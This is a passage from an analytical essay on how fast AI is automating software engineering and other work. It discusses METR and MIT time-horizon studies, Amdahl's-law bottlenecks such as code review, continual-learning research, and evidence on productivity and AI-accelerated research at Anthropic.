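| 1.9 (METR, GPT-5) | 7 months | 0.98 | 4.5 years |

The GPT-5 rows are a better guide than the pooled row, which mixes stronger and weaker models, because the question is how results change when a stronger model replaces a weaker one. Even at METR's current pace, the change takes more than two years, compared with the 16 months implied by Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate. That assumption makes success fall more steeply with task length than METR's curve does.

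The MIT row has the shortest doubling time but by far the slowest progress. MIT's success rates fall so gently with task length that doubling a task's length hardly makes it harder, so a longer horizon reflects only a small improvement. Doubling the horizon raises a 60% success rate by only two percentage points with MIT's slope, compared with 13 points with GPT-5's. If we extend MIT's curve far beyond its data, the best models of late 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a working year, but their 80% horizon was under five minutes. Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

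"Crashing waves" can therefore be a misleading name for METR's results. MIT FutureTech's own announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), describes METR's evidence as models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". Most workers would have some warning, although two or three years is not much time to retrain or reorganize a software team.

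### Why the two slopes differ

The difference between software and other work can't fully explain why the two studies found different slopes, because computer and mathematical tasks also had a gentle slope in MIT's data. METR's very short tasks don't explain it either, since METR's slope was still 0.99 when Mertens and colleagues left them out. The studies also differ in what they asked models to do and how they judged the results.

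| | Kwa and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | software and research tasks | text-based tasks from most occupations |
| What the AI did | ran commands, saw the results and tried again | wrote one answer of up to 700 words |
| Human time | mostly measured | estimated by one worker |
| Success | a program checked the result | a worker judged it usable without edits |

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the nature of the tasks matters most. In their mathematical model, a task contains steps that depend on one another, and one fatal error ruins the result. The slope depends on how quickly the number of these steps grows with the task's length. If METR's tasks have ten times as many dependent steps when they take ten times as long, then MIT's gentler slope implies that its tasks have only 1.8 times as many, all else being equal. This is plausible for much office work,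 since one weak paragraph in a report leaves the rest usable, whereas a mistake early in a debugging session can ruin everything after it.

MIT's prompts may also have removed much of what makes long tasks hard. A worker might spend most of a ten-hour task finding documents, talking to colleagues and revising drafts, while the model gets all the facts in 150 words and writes one answer. In METR's set, longer tasks tend to be messier, with unclear feedback or resources that can run out. Some of the decline METR measured as tasks get longer may therefore come from messiness rather than length, and MIT's tidy scenarios would not reproduce that part.

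The 700-word limit could have made the measured slope either steeper or flatter. Mertens and colleagues argue that it would mainly hurt answers to long tasks, which would make the slope steeper. They also argue that it rarely mattered, because 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words. But the limit also excluded tasks that require long output, such as a working program with its tests and documentation. A model that can write a good page about a week-long project may still be unable to carry it out.

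Errors in the estimated durations would flatten MIT's slope, because some tasks labeled long would really be short and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still explain part of it. When METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four. If MIT's workers were equally accurate and their errors were random, the true slope would be about 0.5. The correction grows quickly with larger errors, so noise may explain more of the gap than the factor of 5.5 suggests.

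However, such errors can't explain why success rose so slowly. The increase from 60% to 70% comes from workers' ratings of older and newer models, and hardly depends on how long the tasks actually take. If the true slope were twice as steep as estimated, the true doubling time would be about twice as long, but the yearly gain in success would stay the same.

Errors in the ratings are more serious because they affect both the slope and the yearly gain. Suppose workers misjudge one in five good answers and one in five bad ones. A true success rate of 90% then appears as 74%, and one of 10% as 26%. This would cut the measured slope by more than half and make progress look correspondingly slower. MIT's checks probably removed many careless workers, but even careful workers find it difficult to judge whether a manager would accept an answer.

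The MIT data also stop at models from August 2025, and those models answered in one attempt without tools. Newer agents can look things up, test their work and correct it. If they gain log-odds on everyday tasks twice as fast as the models MIT tested, the 12 years shrink to six. Until someone repeats the survey with current agents, the 12-year figure describes chatbots in 2024 and 2025 more than it predicts future progress.

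A gentle slope can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. Suppose 100 tasks all take people two hours but differ widely in how hard they are for AI. Each might go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a few months, but if they do so at different times, the average success rate will rise smoothly for years. The MIT figures are averages of this kind. They show that a whole occupation is unlikely to change suddenly, but they don't rule out a sudden change for a worker who does one narrow task.

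Nguyen and Fithian therefore interpret the gentle slope differently, as a sign that the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of AI success in everyday work. On METR's software tasks, that time is a good predictor overall. The slow rise in the success rate is better evidence of gradual progress than a gentle slope, which is not evidence by itself if duration is a poor measure of difficulty.

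Even within software, METR's steep slope may not be typical. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, as METR acknowledges. One of the METR study's main authors wrote that he still didn't know why.

### How realistic METR's tasks are

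In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark can't support any meaningful conclusion about AI progress. He points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he considers more realistic. He also notes that many of the tasks or their solutions were public, so models may have seen them in training.

His main complaint is about the times METR recorded for humans. METR recruited most of the participants through its employees' contacts, had only about three successful timings for each of the longer tasks, and paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on a task earned the full amount. The participants were also unfamiliar with the projects they were working on. On real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times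 as long as the engineers who maintained it.

One of those problems required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes. The AI agents failed all of their attempts, about 30 in total, although a five-minute task should have been well within their ability. Across the problems, contractors' times predicted the agents' success reasonably well, but maintainers' times did not.

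METR accepts much of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. It has also checked whether public tasks distort the results. For most models, removing them changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is just good at the kind of optimization problem that several of them involve.

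Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of the longer tasks, with one point for each of 16 complications, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points. But progress was just as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence that moderate messiness makes AI reach a given success rate later but doesn't slow its improvement. The evidence is much weaker for the messiest work, because no task scored above 8, and METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

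METR's main defence is that its trend would hold even if the human times were badly wrong. If every task really takes a tenth as long as METR thinks, the true horizons are a tenth of the reported ones, but at the current pace they would reach the reported lengths in a year. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, and he is right that this would narrow the range of true lengths and could lengthen the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis couldn't rule out a bias that depends on task length. But a narrower range would also make success fall more steeply as tasks get longer, which would largely offset the slower doubling in the estimate that a task takes 2.3 years to go from 10% to 90% success. That estimate is therefore more robust than the horizons themselves.

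METR (2026) also enlarged the task set and concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measured a slightly different trend. This makes it harder to say exactly which population of software tasks the slope describes.

The most important problem for software companies may be how METR defines success. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model with GPT-5's slope passes the tests on 50% of tasks at its horizon and 87% of tasks a tenth as long. If reviewers reject half of all passing work, whatever its length, they accept its work on only 25% and 43% of those tasks. The slope between those two points then falls from 1.9 to about 0.8, so human review alone could account for a good part of the gap between METR and MIT.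 Under the same assumption, the acceptance rate can't pass 50%, however long the horizon grows, until models improve at whatever reviewers object to.

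## Why one lagging skill can keep a whole job from being automated

If an agent writes a feature in minutes but an engineer needs two hours to review it, the review determines how soon customers get the feature. A job consists of tasks that depend on one another, and any of them can become a bottleneck that limits total output however fast the others become. This gives the threshold picture another explanation for how steady progress can lead to a sudden change without a sudden improvement in any single skill.

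### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes a share f of a job s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − f and the faster part takes f/s, so

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old time, which makes it 5.3 times faster. If AI does that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the job is only ten times faster.

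| Share of the work AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Suppose a job has ten tasks that take equal time, and each year AI learns to do one more of them instantly. The job can be done twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, no human work remains to limit the speed. AI gains skills at a steady rate, but someone who measured only output would see several slow years followed by a surge. Skills can therefore arrive domain by domain even if whole jobs are automated suddenly, as in the threshold picture. Amodei cited Amdahl's law in his February interview with Patel, when he said that AI companies have to remove everything that stops them from "closing the loop".

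The formula is too pessimistic when a company can skip the slow task, for example by releasing an unreviewed prototype. A bottleneck also doesn't protect most of the people who do the job. If a tenth of the work is left, a tenth as many engineers can produce the same amount of software, and the others keep their jobs only if customers want far more.

### What happened in 718 firms

The formula is too optimistic when speeding up one task slows another, which is what the largest study of AI in software firms found. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used about 300 million records of work at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records covered code, project lists and calendars, and came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams.

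The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks, legal approval and trials. Chen and Stratton compared changes in work at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or never did. This comparison isolates the effect of AI if work at both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. They studied assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, separately from agents.

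| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |

The extra code hardly showed up in finished work. Chen and Stratton counted the issues and larger projects that firms completed, and found increases too small to distinguish from zero. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues hadn't become bigger either, judging by a statistical model's estimates of how long an engineer would need for them. Any fall in total employment was no more than 2.9%, although the estimate for engineers alone is less certain and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

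Amdahl's law could explain the gap between code and output even if the other tasks stayed the same. If writing code takes less than 46% of the time needed to finish a piece of software, making it 30% faster raises output by less than 12%. But Chen and Stratton found that agents also made reviewing harder. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

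Suppose a feature takes ten hours, with five for coding, two for review and three for everything else. If an agent halves the coding time, the feature takes 7.5 hours. If the review then takes four hours instead of two, the total is 9.5 hours, and the agent saves only half an hour.

The study measures adoption by whole firms, so its averages include engineers who barely used the tools. Its data end in March 2026, before the models with the longest time horizons came out. Better agents could shorten reviews by writing cleaner code or lengthen them by writing much more code.

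### Checking work whose errors are hard to predict

Review takes so long partly because nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and each change takes an hour to check. If all the faults are in 20 changes of a recognizable kind, the reviewer can check those in 20 hours and accept the rest. If the faults could be anywhere, the reviewer has to check every change, which takes 100 hours.

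Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turns this into a mathematical model. He places all possible tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to fill in the answers between them. For a task at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

error = a × b / (a + b)

The error in the middle of a gap is 0.5 when the gap is 2 units wide and 2 when it is 8 units wide.

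Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet an AI's weaknesses more often than they would expect from counting its gaps. When the known points fall at random, the average gap that users experience is exactly twice the unweighted average.

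Suppose the walker can't see the pylons and will accept an average span of up to 6 metres, so they stay off the bridge. If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average falls to 3.4, so the walker crosses the whole bridge. A walker who can see the pylons would have used the short spans from the start.

The bridge example suggests that the same AI could produce either pattern, depending on whether companies can predict its errors. If they can't, steady improvement can take them from trusting it with nothing to trusting it with everything, as in the threshold picture. Companies that can predict the errors can hand over work one part at a time, as Waymo did with its roads, which fits the domain-by-domain picture. Gans adds that users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but that this is slow when tasks differ in many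 ways. Easy checking also helps, because users can tolerate larger errors if they catch them in time.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking AI's work to become the main limit on the whole economy. In their model, more computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, but verification takes human time, which limits how far its cost can fall. More and more work then becomes easy to hand to AI but too expensive to check, which tempts companies to use the results unchecked. Using AI to check the work can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. Companies that automate junior work also stop producing the experienced people who could check it.

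This is a theory rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on the assumption that checking will keep taking a lot of work. Automated tests already partly reduce that work in software by finding many faults that reviewers would otherwise have to look for. An imperfect AI reviewer could also save a lot of human time, as long as it misses different things from the agent that wrote the code.

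### Judgment about what to build

If AI takes over both writing and reviewing code, the next bottleneck may be deciding what the code should do. When Patel raised memos about a grand vision, Amodei said they were the company's job. Somebody still has to make these decisions, even if they fall outside an engineer's job description. If they take 5% of a team's time and AI does everything else instantly, the team can work at most 20 times faster.

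How much this limit matters depends on how much work one human decision can guide. A single plan might keep a hundred agents busy for a month, so human judgment would be a tiny share of the work. But if every small change raises a new question about what customers want, the number of questions grows with the amount of code. METR's tests suggest that models' own judgment is improving but still marginal.

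The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of AI chips within a few years. He thinks good ideas in his field may then be worth much more than good execution.

### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel put more weight on a different missing skill, learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he asked Amodei when a model would be able to match an editor with six months' experience. Amodei replied that a model with full control of a computer could study the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel wasn't satisfied, because he couldn't coach models even on simple text tasks, which require no computer use.

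Amodei then used coding as an example, saying that unfamiliarity with users' code isn't one of the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, whereas the model reads it into its context, the text it can take into account at once. A context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thought this kind of learning, plus broad knowledge from training, might be enough for his "country of geniuses".

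Patel answered that code is a special case because the codebase acts as an "external scaffold of memory". Most of what an engineer has to learn about a program is in its files, but few other jobs have such a record. For example, a video editor's sense of when a conversation gets dull isn't written down anywhere.

Even in software, written records are incomplete. Code shows what a program does, but often not why, or which customer depends on an odd feature. METR's outside contractors could read the same code as the code's maintainers but were still much slower. A model would also lack this unwritten knowledge, but it reads much faster than a contractor. Learning on the job is therefore probably a smaller obstacle in software than in video editing, and companies can reduce it further by recording more of their decisions.

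By June, Patel had a fuller argument that longer contexts won't be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. A million tokens would therefore take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. In training, by contrast, the model stores less than a tenth of a bit per token, which forces it to keep general lessons instead of a transcript. Patel grants that engineers have ways to shrink the working memory, so memory use is a weaker objection than the lack of generalization.

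Notes are the usual substitute for learning on the job. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting one beginner try it, write down what went wrong and hand the page to the next beginner. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, notes and documents can give a model the information it needs, but it becomes more intelligent only when developers train the next version.

The alternative is to change the weights after each job, which is what people usually mean by continual learning. One method that Patel describes, on-policy self-distillation, would work roughly as follows:

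1. The model works with someone for a week, with the whole week in its context.
2. The original model, without that context, attempts similar work.
3. Training adjusts the original model's weights so that its predictions move closer to those of the model that remembers the week.

This doesn't require a test or a score, so it could work for tasks that no program can check. But changing weights normally takes a huge amount of data, and one person's job supplies little. Cursor, a code editor, keeps training its autocomplete model on how people use it, but that model learns a single task from more than 400 million requests a day.

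### Continual learning since February

In February, Amodei told Patel there was a good chance continual learning would be solved within a year or two. Ten months later, research has advanced, but the models people use still learn mainly through context and notes. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from late October, describes deployed models as "largely static".

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience. In one of their six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries later on. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what it learned becomes wrong. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

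gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its context, achieved about that, at 25.4%. The same model reached 18.2% when it kept a notepad, and ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% at the highest cost. Agents often clung to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Even a perfect learner might not reach 100%, since it would have to explore first, but the comparison between methods still reflects poorly on the specialized memory systems of the time.

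The more recent *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The best one, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt. These low scores are mostly explained by compounding, since an agent with a constant 75% chance at every level would pass about 46% of levels and finish 24% of tasks. The results could therefore come from ordinary errors rather than from trouble learning.

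There are signs of progress on both routes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training models to use a fixed set of good notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. Engram, which works on AI memory, has a commercial interest in the result. On the other route, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tests a separate phase in which a model moves what it learned in context into its weights, using the self-distillation that Patel described. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Downes discusses a November paper in which a model adjusts its own weights, and thinks people may come to see it as a turning point. The researchers tested it by damaging a model and having it repair itself. Restoring a lost ability is easier to define than learning an unfamiliar job, so this result is still far from a model learning the job of Patel's video editor.

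### Other skills that could lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still prevents AI from automating most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists barriers including hard-to-check tasks, learning on the job, long tasks, messy environments, reliability and original insight. Messy environments are especially relevant to software, since engineers deal with colleagues, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. To illustrate the problem of messy environments, AISI cites an experiment in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine and the model failed to make a profit.

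Some of these limits have already changed. According to AISI, humans had the advantage on tasks that take more than a few hours, but METR's latest time horizons are far longer. Most of the experts considered a lack of original insight a major weakness. AI has since produced hundreds of important results in mathematics, though few new theories. AISI mainly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for general AI, so researchers who doubt this might name other obstacles.

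AISI expects that AI will have to improve in all these areas before it can reliably do most intellectual work. If so, the timing depends on the slowest one. Suppose four skills are missing and each has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all four by then is only about 6%. If they all depend on one underlying ability and arrive together, the chance is close to 50%. The evidence that abilities improve together therefore matters even to someone who thinks a job needs all of them.

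### Why Patel changed his mind

On 24 November 2026, Patel said he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack the abilities needed to learn on the job. He still thinks so, but he changed his forecast because he now expects AI to do the research that supplies those abilities.

Patel's argument starts from the rapid progress in mathematics. He observes that mathematicians value a new concept more than a long list of proofs, while AI companies mostly care whether a method works. Trying one idea after another and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields are therefore even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. AI research also has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game.

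The last step is that methods developed for a narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved useful for writing and images. Patel therefore expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects models that can learn as people do to follow.

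Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, and that better training data has come mainly from filtering methods and synthetic text that AI researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. His reply is convincing for predicting text, where the score itself is what developers want to improve. It is less convincing for learning one person's taste in video, although benchmarks like the one from Asawa and colleagues are a start.

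Amdahl's law applies to AI research too. If AI did 90% of the research instantly, progress would be at most ten times faster until AI could also speed up the remaining 10%, which might include choosing the questions or waiting for large experiments to finish. Lambert agrees that experiments will become much easier, but doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature". The two men therefore disagree more about whether research needs something besides engineering than about how fast AI will take over engineering.

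### When one missing skill would make the threshold picture right

Suppose AI can instantly do 90% of the work in ten occupations, and the remaining 10% in each is learning how a particular workplace operates. People still have to do that 10%, so each occupation can speed up at most tenfold. A model that learns on the job would remove this limit from all ten at once, and the threshold picture would be right even though AI had mastered the other skills one by one.

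For automation to surge across many jobs at once, nearly all of them must depend on the same missing skill, and AI must be good at everything else by the time it gains that skill. If AI lacks the product judgment needed for software and the reliability needed for law, each field may have its own late surge, but they will come at different times. People must also be unable to supply the missing skill easily. If one engineer can explain a company's habits to a thousand agents in an afternoon, the need for that engineer will hardly slow automation.

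Learning on the job is the best candidate for the skill that holds back automation, because almost every occupation depends on it. But coding agents became useful without much of it, which suggests that automating software work may not depend on the same skill as automating other work. The skill could also improve in stages. If better learning cuts the human share of the work from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the ceiling on output per worker rises from 10 times the current level to 20 and then 40 times. Output would accelerate, but companies would have several model releases in which to notice the trend.

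## How software work has been automated so far

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but no company has shown that AI does most of an engineer's job. In the February interview, Amodei told Patel that people had mistaken his forecasts about lines of code for forecasts about jobs. He described five stages that he considers very different, though he expects the industry to move through them quickly.

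| Stage | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | Some teams at AI companies are there, but the industry isn't |
| AI writes 100% of the lines | Individual engineers are there |
| AI does 90% of end-to-end software tasks | No published count comes close |
| AI does 100% of the tasks engineers do today | Not reached |
| Demand for engineers is 90% lower | Not reached |

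### Who writes the lines

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many of its teams.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared the claim with Amodei's other remarks and with what Anthropic employees had told him privately. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code (code added to a shared codebase) across the company, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, but few people would understand the prediction that way.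 Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed, and guessed that it would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

Anthropic has since reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. The share was a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but Anthropic would probably have reported reaching 90%. Amodei's statement to Patel in February 2026 that the 90% stage had already "happened at Anthropic" was therefore probably premature for the company as a whole.

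Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey by Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. A 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains put the share at 47%, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). Both survey figures are much less reliable than a company's count of its own code, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

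Some engineers have stopped writing code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written none for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Moving a whole company to AI-written code is harder, because some engineers are reluctant and some systems are risky to change.

These percentages are a poor measure of productivity. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all of the instructions a chip runs, by translating programmers' code, and Amodei agreed that the share of lines is a very weak measure. Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One of his readers disagreed and expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that engineers are still responsible for the code they merge.

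### Handing over whole tasks

Amodei's third stage also covers all the work around the code, such as setting up machines, testing features and writing memos. Anthropic's best evidence on this is how often Claude Code completes requests from Anthropic's staff without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

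A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, which might inflate the figures. The larger problem is that staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so success in 76% of sessions doesn't mean it can do 76% of the work. A figure from September comes closer to measuring what Amodei's stage requires. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. The share may be higher for engineering alone, but 26% is far below 90%.

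Two rewrites from 2026 show how much an agent can do when conditions are favourable. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work of directing the AI and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI usage cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

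A rewrite is unusually easy to check because the old program already does what the new one should do. If the two give different results for the same input, the new one is probably wrong. People had also decided years earlier which features the program needed and how it should handle thousands of odd cases. The rewrites are strong evidence that agents can carry out huge tasks under supervision when the results can be checked, but they don't show that agents could have designed Bun.

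That missing part is the main reason the fourth stage remains out of reach. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. The company tried to measure part of this judgment using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, better 64% of the time.

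Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these results don't mean the model has better judgment than a researcher. The improvement between models is more informative, though each percentage has a standard error of about four points because there were only 129 cases.

### Employment

Demand for engineers has not fallen by anywhere near 90%. Chen and Stratton found at most a small drop in total employment at firms that adopted agents, though their data don't rule out a larger one among engineers. Young engineers have done worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. That decline began well before coding agents were very useful, so agents can't explain all of it. The data also end too early to show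 the effect of the agents of 2026.

Employment also depends on how much software customers want. If each engineer becomes ten times as productive, companies need 90% fewer engineers if demand for software stays the same, 70% fewer if it triples, and the same number if it grows tenfold. Amodei expects engineers to find new work managing AI even after it can do everything they do today, so he puts the fall in demand for engineers last.

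### From a slowdown to a speed-up

The best early evidence on productivity came from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

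METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

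The true effect was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and two like the one just described. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 48%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR still concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up, but warned that this kind of trial had become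 unreliable.

Amodei told Patel the same month that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps only 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In the same interview, he said AI already wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. His speed-up estimate is much closer to Greenblatt's guess than to that of Greenblatt's reader.

Workers report far larger gains. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. It also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR surveyed 349 technical workers that spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only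 1.4 to 2 times as much value, presumably because some of the extra work wasn't worth much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most recent evidence measures how fast a company's models improve, which avoids the problem of timing individual tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

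METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

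METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes contributed more in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public part is good evidence of some acceleration, but the figure of two depends heavily on trusting METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although one member of the team had declined a job offer there.

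Anthropic had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

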